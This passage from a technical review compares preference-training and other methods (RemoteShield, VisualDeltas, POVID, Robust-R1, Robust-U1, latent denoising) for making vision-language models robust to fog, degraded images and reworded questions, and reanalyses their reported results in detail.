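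| State of the model | "7" (preferred) | "6" (rejected) | DPO loss | With 0.1 × SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| "7" rises | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.371 | 0.381 |
| "7" falls | 0.10 | 0.00006 | 0.371 | 0.601 |

In the last row, most of the probability has gone to other answers, such as "8", and the model is less likely to be right than before training. The DPO loss alone is the same for both outcomes. With the extra term, the loss is clearly lower for the outcome in which the probability of "7" rises. Each DPO update is meant to raise the probability of the preferred answer, so the bad outcome is not expected. It can still happen because the same weights produce all the answers, so lowering the probability of one can lower others too.

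The extra SFT term also changes how ties affect training. When every answer in the pool is the same correct label, DPO has no effect, but the SFT term still reinforces the label. If the pool contains only wrong answers and the program keeps that pool, the SFT term trains the model to imitate a wrong answer. RemoteShield's training therefore combines preference learning with a small amount of SFT on the model's own best answers.

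### VisualDeltas: learning from the degraded image without training on it

In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also collect answers to clean and degraded images, but use them differently. They ask the model an identically worded question about both images, then label the answer to the clean image as preferred and the answer to the degraded image as rejected. They then run ordinary DPO, showing the model only the clean image. The model learns to avoid answering a question about a clean image as it would if the image were degraded.

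By default, the degraded image has 10% of the original width and height, so 1% of the pixels. The method needs such strong degradation because the two answers have to differ. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 67.1% right at full size, 66.6% at 40% of the width and height, and 33.4% at 10%.

In the label-free version, Huang and colleagues assume that the answer to the clean image is better and keep every pair. In the label-based version, they keep a pair only if the answer to the clean image is right and the answer to the degraded image is wrong. The table groups 1,584 HiTab questions by whether each of the two answers is correct and shows what a model would learn from each kind of pair.

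| Clean image | Degraded image | Share | Label-free training | Label-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 38.3% | Moves towards the right answer | Keeps the pair |
| Right | Right | 28.8% | Learns differences in reasoning or style | Drops it |
| Wrong | Wrong | 28.3% | Prefers one wrong answer to another | Drops it |
| Wrong | Right | 4.6% | Moves towards the wrong answer | Drops it |

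The assumption behind the label-free version holds in 89% of the pairs where exactly one answer is right. That is fairly reliable for a method that needs no correct answers, although more than half of all pairs give no information about which final answer is right. Those pairs can still teach the model habits such as giving shorter answers, because the answers include written reasoning and the model tends to write more when the image is poor. The version that uses labels keeps 2,841 of the 7,417 HiTab training questions.

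Huang and colleagues train only on clean images so that training matches normal use. VisualDeltas therefore never rewards a guess of "7" when cloud hides two of the seven aircraft, whereas RemoteShield does. It would use "5" only as a rejected answer when all seven are visible. However, its loss does not directly improve answers to degraded images, so any improvement on them has to carry over from better use of clean ones.

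### Earlier methods from 2024

Researchers began using altered images to produce rejected answers mostly as a way to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that the image doesn't show. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, POVID. For its preferred answers, POVID used the existing answers in 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data.

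POVID uses two kinds of rejected answer. GPT-4V creates the first kind by inserting plausible errors into the correct answer, such as adding fishing poles to a description of two men in a boat. The second kind comes from adding noise to the image during training. At each position in the correct answer, the program gives the model the noisy image and the correct words so far, then records the model's most probable next word. In one example, the correct word after "there are a knife and" is "plate", but with some noise the most probable word is "fork", which often appears next to "knife" in text. With too much noise it is "pixel", so the noise has to be moderate.

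The loss combines three log-ratios, each with its own coefficient:

α × log-ratio(correct answer, clean image) − β₁ × log-ratio(edited answer, clean image) − β₂ × log-ratio(noise-induced answer, noisy image)

The last term uses a different image from the others, so the Z terms in the DPO derivation no longer cancel. The formula is a reasonable training signal, but the DPO derivation doesn't fully justify it. POVID also lowers a wrong answer's probability on the noisy image but, unlike RemoteShield, doesn't raise the correct answer's probability there.

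*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) removed the need for correct answers with a method called SeVa. The model generates both the preferred and the rejected answers, using altered copies of the images for the rejected ones, and is then trained on the pairs with DPO. The paper compares this to contrastive learning, in which a model learns to separate a matching example from non-matching ones, but with only one non-matching example each time.

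STIC also needs no labels for its pairs. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, had the model describe 6,000 unlabelled photographs. A detailed, step-by-step prompt produced the preferred description. To get the rejected one, they lowered the image's resolution, distorted its colours, or used a prompt that invited the model to invent objects. In one example, the model correctly described a skier's jacket as blue and yellow, but called it purple after a colour change. If the change made the jacket look purple, that description is wrong only for the original image, so the pair makes sense only when the model trains on the original.

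Deng and colleagues add the negative log-probability of the preferred description to the DPO loss, the same kind of term that rpo_alpha switches on. They later fine-tune the model on a small amount of existing question-answering data, with the model's own descriptions added to the prompts.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed mDPO to address a different weakness, which is that a model can learn from the text alone that one answer is better than another. mDPO adds a comparison to ordinary DPO that keeps the preferred answer fixed and changes the image. Training then favours a larger rise in that answer's probability with the original image than with a cropped one.

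Lowering the correct answer's probability on a cropped image makes sense if the crop removes the evidence for that answer. With light fog it would be counterproductive, because the model could lower its loss by becoming less sure of a correct answer that the image still supports. RemoteShield instead raises the correct answer's probability on the perturbed input. Whether training should raise or lower this probability depends on whether the alteration leaves the answer visible.

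The table compares the designs. For SeVa and STIC, the original image is the most likely training input.

| Design | Source of the rejected answer | Input trained on | Labels needed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | GPT-4V's edits, and the model's errors on a noisy image | Clean image, plus the noisy image for errors it caused | Correct answers | Less invented content |
| SeVa | The model's answer to an altered image | Probably the clean image | None | Better understanding of images and users' requests |
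| STIC | The model's description of a corrupted image, or its reply to a misleading prompt | Probably the clean image | None for the pairs | Better descriptions and reasoning |
| mDPO | Existing preference pairs; a cropped image replaces the rejected answer in the added term | Clean and cropped images | Existing preferences | Less invented content |
| VisualDeltas, label-free | The model's answer to a degraded image | Clean image | None | Better use of visual detail |
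| VisualDeltas, label-based | The same, if that answer is wrong and the clean one is right | Clean image | Correct answers | Better use of visual detail |
| RemoteShield | The lowest-scoring answer from all four conditions | Clean input and fully perturbed input | Correct answers | Accurate, consistent answers despite fog and loose wording |

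## What the preference-training experiments found

RemoteShield answers perturbed questions much more accurately than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from. But on two of the three tasks, nearly all of the gain also appears on clean inputs, so it comes from being better at the task rather than more robust to fog and loose wording.

### RemoteShield and the untrained model

Min and colleagues took the roughly 20,000 training tasks, with more than 14,000 images, from GeoChat-Instruct, GeoChat's training set. Each update uses 96 examples, so the eight passes over the data take at most about 3,300 updates.

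The table gives the scores before and after training. Drops are in percentage points, and the other figures are in percent.

| Task and model | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | RPD | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scene classification** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 68.23 | 63.33 | 4.90 | 7.18 | 82.27 |
| RemoteShield | 75.13 | 70.73 | 4.40 | 5.86 | 85.13 |
| **Question answering** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 71.38 | 58.34 | 13.04 | 18.26 | 71.31 |
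| RemoteShield | 89.47 | 86.65 | 2.82 | 3.15 | 91.72 |
| **Visual grounding** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 53.95 | 49.35 | 4.60 | 8.53 | 59.34 |
| RemoteShield | 68.50 | 64.40 | 4.10 | 5.99 | 65.86 |

RemoteShield has a lower RPD and a higher CCA than every existing model in the comparison on all three tasks, but it doesn't always have the highest accuracy. EarthDial is 3.4 points more accurate on clean satellite questions and 6.7 points less accurate on perturbed ones, so RemoteShield is more accurate overall when more than about a third of a user's inputs resemble the perturbed ones.

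### Better at the task or more robust?

The gain on perturbed inputs splits exactly into two parts:

gain on perturbed inputs = gain on clean inputs + reduction in the drop

| Task | Gain on perturbed inputs | Gain on clean inputs | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 7.40 | 6.90 | 0.50 |
| Question answering | 28.31 | 18.09 | 10.22 |
| Visual grounding | 15.05 | 14.55 | 0.50 |

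In grounding, 97% of the gain also appears on clean inputs. The remaining half point amounts to 10 of the 2,000 test examples. If fog and rewording change each model's result on a tenth of the examples, the difference between two models' drops in score has a standard error of about one point, so half a point could easily be chance. The same goes for scene classification.

RPD makes the improvement look larger because it divides by the clean score, which rose. If RemoteShield still lost 4.60 points in grounding, its RPD would be 6.7% (4.60 / 68.50), compared with 8.5% before training. The higher clean score therefore accounts for about 70% of the fall in RPD.

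The relative measure has some merit, since a model with more correct answers can lose more of them. If RemoteShield lost the same share of its clean grounding score as the untrained model, its score would drop by 5.84 points. It drops by 4.10, which is 1.74 fewer. Even by this more favorable measure, robustness accounts for only a small part of the 15-point gain.

In question answering, by contrast, the drop shrinks from about 910 of the 7,000 questions to about 200, a change far too large to be chance. The model may have learned to read foggy images and casual questions better, or to give a short answer in the expected form however the question is worded. The untrained model's CCA of 71.31% is low for a test with many yes/no questions, possibly because it sometimes answered casual questions in full sentences, which exact matching would mark wrong even when they were right. The same problem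 may have affected GeoChat. Scoring the untrained model's answers more leniently would show how much of the 10-point improvement comes from the form of the answers.

The rise in CCA is also hard to interpret, because CCA has no clean-against-clean baseline and DPO can make a model's sampled answers more consistent on any input. In very thin fog (strength 0.10), RemoteShield's grounding CCA is 82.27%, already 3.6 points above the untrained model's. The gap in the main test is 6.5 points, so more consistent sampling may explain a good part of the higher agreement.

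### Which parts of the training matter

Min and colleagues trained several variants of the model, each with something removed or changed. They tested these only on visual grounding.

| Training | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | RPD | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.95 | 49.35 | 4.60 | 8.53 | 59.34 |
| SFT on clean data | 56.40 | 46.25 | 10.15 | 18.00 | 46.05 |
| SFT on clean and perturbed data | 51.05 | 48.20 | 2.85 | 5.58 | 52.30 |
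| SFT on preferred answers | 62.15 | 58.20 | 3.95 | 6.36 | 64.14 |
| DPO, answers to clean inputs only | 63.55 | 56.75 | 6.80 | 10.70 | 64.26 |
| DPO, answers to perturbed inputs only | 64.65 | 57.10 | 7.55 | 10.29 | 62.79 |
| DPO, one answer per condition | 67.00 | 60.65 | 6.35 | 9.48 | 61.83 |
| DPO, two-turn dialogue | 54.30 | 48.40 | 5.90 | 10.87 | 58.13 |
| RemoteShield | 68.50 | 64.40 | 4.10 | 5.99 | 65.86 |

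Further training on clean satellite data, with no fog or casual wording, makes the model slightly better on clean inputs but worse on perturbed ones, and the drop between the two more than doubles. This supports the earlier suggestion that GeoChat's specialized training made it depend on familiar images and wording.

Adding perturbed data to the fine-tuning cuts the drop to 2.85 points and gives the lowest RPD in the table, 5.58%. Min and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy fell by 2.90 points on clean inputs and by 1.15 on perturbed ones, so the gap narrowed because the clean score fell further. Agreement also fell. The one exception is gIoU, a measure of how well the boxes overlap, which rose slightly on perturbed inputs, from 43.18 to 44.56.

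Measured by how much accuracy drops when inputs are perturbed, exposure to perturbed examples restored the robustness lost in clean fine-tuning, but it did not raise accuracy. Min and colleagues nonetheless conclude that exposure isn't enough to restore robustness.

Fine-tuning the model on the best of its own sampled answers works much better than fine-tuning it on the dataset's reference answers. It raises grounding accuracy on perturbed inputs by 8.85 points over the untrained model. RemoteShield's full method also trains on the rejected answers, which adds another 6.20 points. The preferred answers alone therefore account for about 59% of the full method's 15.05-point gain.

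The rejected answers also don't seem to steer the model away from unstable outputs, although Min and colleagues credit them with doing so. In this test, they improve grounding in general, raising accuracy by 6.35 points on clean inputs and 6.20 on perturbed ones. The drop from clean to perturbed inputs therefore stays about the same (3.95 points without them and 4.10 with them), and CCA rises by less than two points.

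It isn't obvious why the model would learn more from its own answers than from the reference answers. The format of the boxes may be one reason. GeoChat and Qwen3-VL write coordinates on different scales, so if the reference boxes kept GeoChat's scale, the model would have to learn a new box format during fine-tuning as well as where to put the boxes. Min and colleagues leave the exact definitions of the variants to a supplement. It would also help to know how much they tuned the two weaker SFT variants, since training on correct boxes would normally raise clean accuracy by more than 2.45 points.

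The three variants that change the pool of candidate answers are the best evidence in this table that the method improves robustness. When the pool contains answers to only clean or only perturbed inputs, clean accuracy still rises by about 10 points, but the drop grows to 6.80 or 7.55 points, more than the untrained model's 4.60. With answers from all four conditions it is 4.10. (The RPD of 10.29% for the perturbed-only pool doesn't match the accuracies beside it, which give 11.68%, so one of the three figures is wrong.)

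A one-sided pool may also be smaller, because the full pool has answers from four conditions. With fewer answers to choose from, the best is usually less good and the worst less bad. However, the variant with one answer per condition has only four answers in its pool and still beats both one-sided variants on clean and perturbed inputs. If the one-sided pools had at least four answers each, the variety of answers matters more than the number. Drawing several answers per condition instead of one adds 1.50 points on clean inputs and 3.75 on perturbed ones.

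The two-turn variant puts the clean and perturbed versions into one conversation, and almost all the benefit disappears. Min and colleagues take this to mean that the two versions work better as parallel examples than as successive turns. A simpler explanation may be that, if the clean version comes first, the model can repeat its earlier answer in the second turn without learning to interpret the foggy image. At test time, it sees a single foggy image and has no earlier answer to copy.

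None of the variants uses DPO with the same answer pairs on clean inputs alone, so the experiments don't show whether training on perturbed inputs reduces the drop or whether well-chosen pairs are enough. A larger gap is that the ablations cover only grounding, where the full method reduces the drop by just half a point, and not question answering, where it reduces the drop by 10 points.

### Stronger fog

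The fog test includes strengths well above the 0.45 used in training. Min and colleagues say that RemoteShield has a flatter curve than the untrained model, citing the range from 0.50 to 0.70. The comparison looks different over the full range. The losses below are in percentage points, and those in the middle row are calculated by subtraction.

| Fog strength | Accuracy lost, untrained | Accuracy lost, RemoteShield | CCA lost, untrained | CCA lost, RemoteShield |
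|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 8.90 | 7.10 | 12.76 | 10.04 |
| Rest of the range | 9.25 | 11.15 | 24.94 | 22.06 |
| Whole range, 0.10 to 0.85 | 18.15 | 18.25 | 37.70 | 32.10 |

From the thinnest fog to the thickest, RemoteShield and the untrained model lose almost the same number of accuracy points. RemoteShield loses fewer points in the highlighted range and more outside it, and its lead is 15.0 points in the thinnest fog and 14.9 in the thickest. Because RemoteShield starts from a higher score, it loses a smaller share of that score, 27% compared with 34% for the untrained model.

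The claim holds better for agreement. RemoteShield's CCA falls by 5.6 points less over the whole range, and by less both inside and outside the highlighted part. Its boxes move less as the fog thickens, but this doesn't keep more of them above the threshold for a correct answer.

The higher starting point is still valuable to users. RemoteShield gets 50.60% of the boxes right in the thickest fog, not far below the untrained model's 53.85% in the thinnest fog.

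### Look-alike letters

RemoteShield did better than the baselines on all four styles of rewording it saw in training. To test a change it hadn't seen, Min and colleagues replaced some English letters in the questions with Cyrillic ones that look identical. The Cyrillic "а" in "аpron" has a different character code from the English "a", so the word breaks into different tokens. RemoteShield scored 67.20% for accuracy and 79.19% for CCA, ahead of the untrained model and the model fine-tuned on mixed data.

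Min and colleagues do not state whether the images in this test also had fog. The scores suggest that the images were clean or only lightly fogged, so this is probably a test of wording alone. The CCA is far above the 65.86% of the main perturbed test and close to the 82.27% in very thin fog, and the accuracy is closer to the clean score (68.50%) than to the perturbed one (64.40%).

When the images were clean, the strange letters lowered RemoteShield's score by 1.3 points, which is a good result. But RemoteShield is already 14.55 points ahead of the untrained model on clean inputs, so a lead with the strange letters doesn't show that robustness carried over to a new kind of change. A fairer comparison is how many points each model loses to the strange letters.

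### VisualDeltas on clean images

VisualDeltas trains only on clean images and uses degraded ones just to produce rejected answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters separately on each of three datasets. HiTab has questions about complex tables, VQA v2 has questions about everyday photographs, and GQA has multi-step reasoning questions about photographs. They also tested the models on two datasets they didn't train on, WikiTQ (tables from Wikipedia) and MathVision (mathematics with diagrams).

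The table shows how far the label-free version changed accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

| Model and training set | HiTab | WikiTQ | VQA v2 | GQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B** | | | | | |
| HiTab | +4.0 | +0.8 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| VQA v2 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +4.8 | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| GQA | +2.3 | +1.8 | +3.9 | +3.4 | +0.4 |
| **3B** | | | | | |
| HiTab | +2.7 | +13.7 | +5.3 | +4.4 | +1.0 |
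| VQA v2 | +1.3 | +13.8 | +4.4 | +5.2 | −0.4 |
| GQA | +1.3 | +13.7 | +2.9 | +5.0 | −0.7 |

Most gains are between 1 and 5 points, and they carry over to datasets outside training. The 7B model trained on VQA v2 gets slightly worse on WikiTQ, and MathVision scores barely change. Huang and colleagues attribute the MathVision result to its simple diagrams, on which an untrained model scores about the same at any resolution. If so, VisualDeltas would improve how a model uses visual detail without improving its reasoning.

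The smallest score changes mean little, because the same untrained 7B model scores 67.93% on HiTab in the main results and 67.11% in a separate resolution test, a difference of 13 questions.

The small model's gain of almost 14 points on WikiTQ is suspiciously large, and it is the same whether the model trained on tables or photographs. The untrained model scores only 38.45% on WikiTQ, compared with 58.96% on HiTab. Perhaps it often fails to give its WikiTQ answers in the required format, and training on any of the three sets corrects this. Ordinary SFT on the model's own correct answers also raises its WikiTQ score by 7 to 10 points.

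SFT did worse than VisualDeltas on benchmarks the model wasn't trained on. Training the 7B model with SFT on VQA v2 lowered its MathVision score by 6.5 points, and training it with SFT on GQA lowered its HiTab score by 3.7. VisualDeltas caused no loss that large. Specialized training often damages other abilities, so this result is useful even to someone who doesn't care about degraded images.

The label-based version, which uses the correct answers to filter the pairs, does better in some cases and slightly worse in others. Its largest advantage for the 7B model comes when training and testing are both on GQA, where the gain is 7.6 points instead of 3.4.

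Huang and colleagues also made preference pairs that favored a 32-billion-parameter model's answers over the 7B model's own. Training on these pairs raised the 7B model's WikiTQ score by 4.2 points but lowered its MathVision score by 3.0. Its score on HiTab, the dataset it trained on, fell marginally.

### Does the degraded image matter?

Part of the benefit could come from contrasting right answers with wrong ones, whatever made them wrong. To test this, Huang and colleagues used only clean images, sampled several answers to each, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows the total gain over several tests, in percentage points.

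| Model and training set | Wrong answers from degraded images | Wrong answers from clean images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HiTab | 10.23 | 10.21 | 0.02 |
| 7B, VQA v2 | 10.39 | 8.34 | 2.05 |
| 7B, GQA | 12.84 | 9.12 | 3.72 |
| 3B, HiTab | 10.10 | 9.42 | 0.68 |
| 3B, VQA v2 | 9.85 | 8.50 | 1.35 |
| 3B, GQA | 10.95 | 8.91 | 2.04 |

Training on clean images alone gives between 71% and almost 100% of the gain. With HiTab and the 7B model, the degraded images add nothing. The two figures that Huang and colleagues compare to argue for a clear benefit, 10.23 and 8.34, come from different training sets.

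The totals evidently leave out WikiTQ, although the description says they cover every test. For the 7B model trained on HiTab, the gains on the other four tests add up to exactly 10.23. The largest advantage of degraded images in the table, 3.72 points, is therefore a sum over four tests and averages less than one point per test. Degraded images are still an easy way to get wrong answers, especially from a model that rarely makes mistakes on clean images.

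The degradation has to be strong. The next table gives the 7B model's accuracy after label-free training with different degrees of shrinking.

| Width and height kept | Trained and tested on HiTab | Trained on VQA v2, tested on WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.91% | 65.40% |
| 20% | 70.71% | 63.80% |
| 40% | 70.52% | 63.50% |
| 60% | 67.42% | 61.90% |
| 80% | 66.79% | 58.00% |
| No training | 67.93% | 66.40% |

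Training can harm the model when the images are only mildly shrunk. An image at 80% of its width and height is as easy to read as the original, and the untrained model scores slightly higher on HiTab at that size (67.99% compared with 67.11%). Always labelling the answer to the full-size image as better therefore gets many pairs backwards, and DPO trains the model on differences unrelated to quality.

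Huang and colleagues describe an inverted U, with performance peaking at moderate degradation, but their results show only the rising side. Shrinking images to 10%, the strongest degradation they tried, was best or tied for best in 25 of the 30 combinations of training set, model and test. Finding the decline would require stronger degradation, such as 5% or a blank image. Gaussian noise and motion blur worked about as well as shrinking, so the amount of degradation seems to matter more than the type.

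*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found something similar in preference training for reasoning. It paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model and selected the pairs whose reasoning differed most in quality. Training on the top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and sometimes better. RemoteShield also favours wide differences, since it takes the best and worst answers from a pool, but it sets no minimum difference.

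### VisualDeltas on degraded images

Huang and colleagues ran one test of robustness, in which they gave the trained 7B models test images shrunk to 10% of their width and height. They had used the same degradation to produce the rejected answers. The table shows the earlier split for the label-based model trained on HiTab.

| Test | Untrained: clean / degraded | Trained: clean / degraded | Gain on degraded images | Gain on clean images | Reduction in the drop |
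|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 67.93 / 33.46 | 71.40 / 37.44 | 3.98 | 3.47 | 0.51 |
| WikiTQ | 66.40 / 40.00 | 69.90 / 50.95 | 10.95 | 3.50 | 7.45 |
| VQA v2 | 60.00 / 50.55 | 63.55 / 55.05 | 4.50 | 3.55 | 0.95 |
| GQA | 39.95 / 33.40 | 42.90 / 36.65 | 3.25 | 2.95 | 0.30 |
| MathVision | 24.87 / 23.95 | 25.13 / 24.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

As with RemoteShield, most of the gain from VisualDeltas also appears on clean images, and a single test accounts for nearly all the improvement in robustness. Huang and colleagues emphasize the 10.95-point gain on WikiTQ as evidence that VisualDeltas makes a model robust.

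The SFT results weaken that argument. After SFT on HiTab, with no degraded images and no rejected answers, the drop on WikiTQ is 20.55 points, compared with 26.40 for the untrained model and 18.95 for VisualDeltas. All nine trained models, whatever the method and training set, have a WikiTQ drop between 19.0 and 21.4 points, so something common to all the training must explain most of the reduction. It may again be the form of the answer, if the untrained model often rambles or gives no final answer when a table is hard to read.

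The label-free model trained on HiTab has a slightly larger drop on HiTab itself than the untrained model (35.5 points compared with 34.5). On MathVision, its degraded score falls from 23.95% to 22.37%. SFT does much worse there, with degraded scores between 15.89% and 18.55%, so VisualDeltas is the safer of the two kinds of training, although this benefit is separate from robustness.

The test images are also extremely degraded. At 1% of the original pixels, much of the text in a table is illegible, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing. No test used mild blur, haze or reworded questions, and none measured agreement between answers.

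### Familiar tests and missing replications

RemoteShield's tests resemble its training. Qwen3.5-27B reworded the questions for both in the same four styles, so RemoteShield may have learned Qwen's particular way of rewording as well as casual language in general. The same program added the fog in both, at the same strength. The grounding test examples come from GeoChat-Bench, which is from the same family as the GeoChat-Instruct training data, so their phrasing and the way boxes are drawn are probably similar.

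The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) finds that specialized satellite models have their clearest advantage when the test data and task format are close to their training data, and that the advantage is not consistent across tasks. So familiarity with the image source could make RemoteShield's grounding gain larger than it would be on another organization's images. Familiarity can't explain all of the gain, because SFT on clean data from the same source gained only 2.45 points.

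Neither study reports repeated training runs with different random seeds. For a grounding score of 64.40% on 2,000 examples, the choice of test examples alone gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, and differences between training runs add to this. The gap of more than 14 points between RemoteShield and the untrained model is probably too large to be due to this variation, but the half-point reductions in the drop and the 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy from drawing several answers per condition could be.

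As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either result. *P²-DPO* (2026) develops a related method but does not repeat these experiments. Its rejected answer comes from an image with added noise, and its preferred answer comes from the clean image and is strengthened by a special way of choosing tokens. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) re-evaluated GeoChat, EarthDial, RemoteReasoner and other satellite models under identical conditions, but RemoteShield is not among the baselines it names.

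Running RemoteShield and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on the robustness part of OmniEarth would test RemoteShield's training on images and questions that its developers didn't prepare. That part has questions about degraded images and a separate check of semantic consistency. *SkyNative* (2026), which introduces another satellite model, reports results on both. On degraded images, GeoChat scores 25.3%, VHM 37.8% and SkyNative 63.4%. On semantic consistency, all five models in the comparison score between 25.8% and 28.7%, so SkyNative has a large lead on degraded images but almost none in consistency.

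## Other methods for making answers robust

Preference learning changes which answers a model favours. Other methods have the model describe the damage or repair the image before it answers, train its internal vectors directly, or compare the answers it gives to several versions of one question. Another method trains the model to ask the user for missing information.

### Describing the damage first

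In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model names each degradation and its strength, explains how it affects the picture, works out what the undamaged image would show, and draws a conclusion. The training set has 10,000 questions about everyday photographs. A program adds random mixtures of 16 degradations, such as motion blur, compression and darkness, and records the type and strength of each. GPT-4o is then given the correct answer and writes the reasoning.

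A quarter of the examples go to supervised fine-tuning and the rest to a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to one input, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the above-average answers more probable:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward has one part for describing the damage accurately and another for reasoning of a suitable length. Neither part depends on whether the answer is correct, so this stage can improve accuracy only indirectly.

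To score the description, the program compares every degradation the model names with every one the image has:

reward = Σ (1 − difference in strength if the types match, otherwise −1)

If the image has compression of strength 0.60 and the model predicts 0.44, the reward is 0.84. When an image has several degradations, the printed formula can give a complete answer a lower reward than a partial one. With three degradations, a model that identifies all three perfectly gets 3 matching pairs and 6 mismatched ones, for a reward of 3 − 6 = −3, while a model that identifies only one gets 1 − 2 = −1. The code may count pairs differently, since training with this reward helped a little.

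On R-Bench, which has multiple-choice questions, short answers and captions at three levels of degradation, the overall score rises from 48.5 to 50.2 out of 100. Fine-tuning without the written reasoning lowers the score to 44.7. Tang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential, but most of that drop comes from captions, which a model trained to give bare answers would probably write badly anyway.

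### Restoring the image first

A written description of fog can't bring back a thin wing, so the same group next had the model repair the picture. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, start from BAGEL, a model that can generate images as well as interpret them, and train it in three stages:

1. It learns to restore photographs from 750,000 pairs of clean and degraded images. To restore one, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by the degraded image.
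2. Reinforcement learning rewards restored images that resemble the clean original.
3. It learns to answer questions with both the degraded and the restored image in view.

The reward in the second stage adds two scores. One compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. The other compares the CLIP vectors of the restored and clean images:

semantic reward = exp(−5 × (1 − similarity))

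A similarity of 0.9 earns 0.61. This part is meant to catch restorations that look sharp but show the wrong thing.

Both methods were also tested on three standard benchmarks with random degradations added to the images. The table splits each method's gain at full degradation strength in the same way as for RemoteShield, in percentage points over the method's starting model.

| Method and test | Gain on degraded images | Gain on clean images | Reduction in the drop |
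|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-R1, MMMB | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Robust-R1, MMStar | 0.87 | 2.13 | −1.26 |
| Robust-R1, RealWorldQA | 2.61 | 2.49 | 0.12 |
| Robust-U1, MMMB | 4.70 | 2.83 | 1.87 |
| Robust-U1, MMStar | 4.27 | 1.07 | 3.20 |
| Robust-U1, RealWorldQA | 4.32 | 4.05 | 0.27 |

Robust-R1 improves on the general accuracy of its starting model, but its accuracy drop on degraded images is practically unchanged on two tests and larger on the third. The Robust-R1 paper nevertheless claims a markedly smaller drop than all its baselines. Robust-U1 reduces the drop on two of the three tests.

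On R-Bench, Robust-U1 scores 74.0 and Robust-R1 scores 50.2, but this gap is weak evidence about which method is better because BAGEL, the model Robust-U1 starts from, already scores 57.7 before training. Captions account for about 70% of Robust-U1's 16.3-point gain over BAGEL. Caption scores rise by about 35 points, compared with 6 for multiple-choice questions and 8 for short answers. They rise slightly more under mild degradation than under severe degradation, which would be surprising if the gain came from restoring lost detail. A change in how the model writes captions could explain this pattern.

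However, a better caption style can't fully explain the improvement, because with restoration switched off the trained model scores only 56.1 on degraded images, compared with 78.2 on clean ones. Scores for each task with restoration off would help show how much caption style contributes. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret, since their gain grows from 1.8 points under mild degradation to 9.8 under severe degradation.

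Tang and colleagues also argue that restoration has to help the model answer questions, not just make the image look cleaner. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning barely improves the usual measure of image quality but adds about 13 points on R-Bench. However, the higher score appears to include the third training stage, while the lower one doesn't. When both scores exclude that stage, the gain is 6.5 points (from 59.7 to 66.2), which supports the argument less strongly.

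A simpler design puts an existing restoration program in front of an ordinary model. With four such programs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores between 45.8 and 55.1 on R-Bench, well below Robust-U1. This comparison is again between different models, and nobody reports results for BAGEL with an external restorer. In a separate table, a "standard" model with no restoration scores 62.0. If that model is also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all four programs made its answers worse, as the simple denoiser did in the small study of typing errors and image noise.

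Restoration can also invent details. An unreadable number plate, for example, may become sharp but show a made-up number. Tang and colleagues measured how often this matters by comparing answers to restored images with answers to the clean originals. In 4.1% of cases the answer was right for the clean image but wrong for the restored one, and in 0.8% the reverse was true. For untrained BAGEL, the first figure was 15.6%. A comparison with answers to the degraded image would be more useful to a user, whose alternative to restoring the image is leaving it alone.

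### Training the internal vectors

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, damage the vectors that the language model receives instead of the image. By default, training adds random noise to 10% of the visual tokens and replaces another 2% with a blank marker. For an image with 576 tokens, that is about 58 noisy tokens and 12 blank ones. The more important patches get the noise, which leaves part of their content intact:

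noisy vector = (1 − τ) × clean vector + τ × random noise, with τ between 0 and 0.15

Halfway through the language model, a small extra network tries to reconstruct the encoder's clean vectors at the damaged positions. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the loss is the squared distance between them, which equals

2 − 2 × cosine similarity

so a similarity of 0.8 costs 0.4. Two further losses preserve the pattern of similarities among the patches and keep each reconstruction closer to its own patch than to the others. All this is added to the normal loss for predicting the answer. After training, the extra network is removed, and the model runs at its usual speed.

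The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the strongest noise, next to that of a model trained identically without denoising.

| Model and test | Baseline: clean / noisy | Latent denoising: clean / noisy | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 / 57.4 | 63.5 / 60.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GQA | 60.2 / 47.3 | 64.6 / 53.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextVQA | 81.8 / 34.1 | 83.7 / 36.5 | 0.5 |
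| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | 83.0 / 23.4 | 85.4 / 26.1 | 0.3 |

Latent denoising raises LLaVA-1.5's GQA score under noise by 3.0 points, of which 1.6 also appear on clean images and 1.4 are added robustness. Noise lowers Qwen2.5-VL's score by nearly 48 points on text in photographs and 60 on charts, but latent denoising hardly changes either loss, and better internal vectors can't supply letters that are missing from the pixels.

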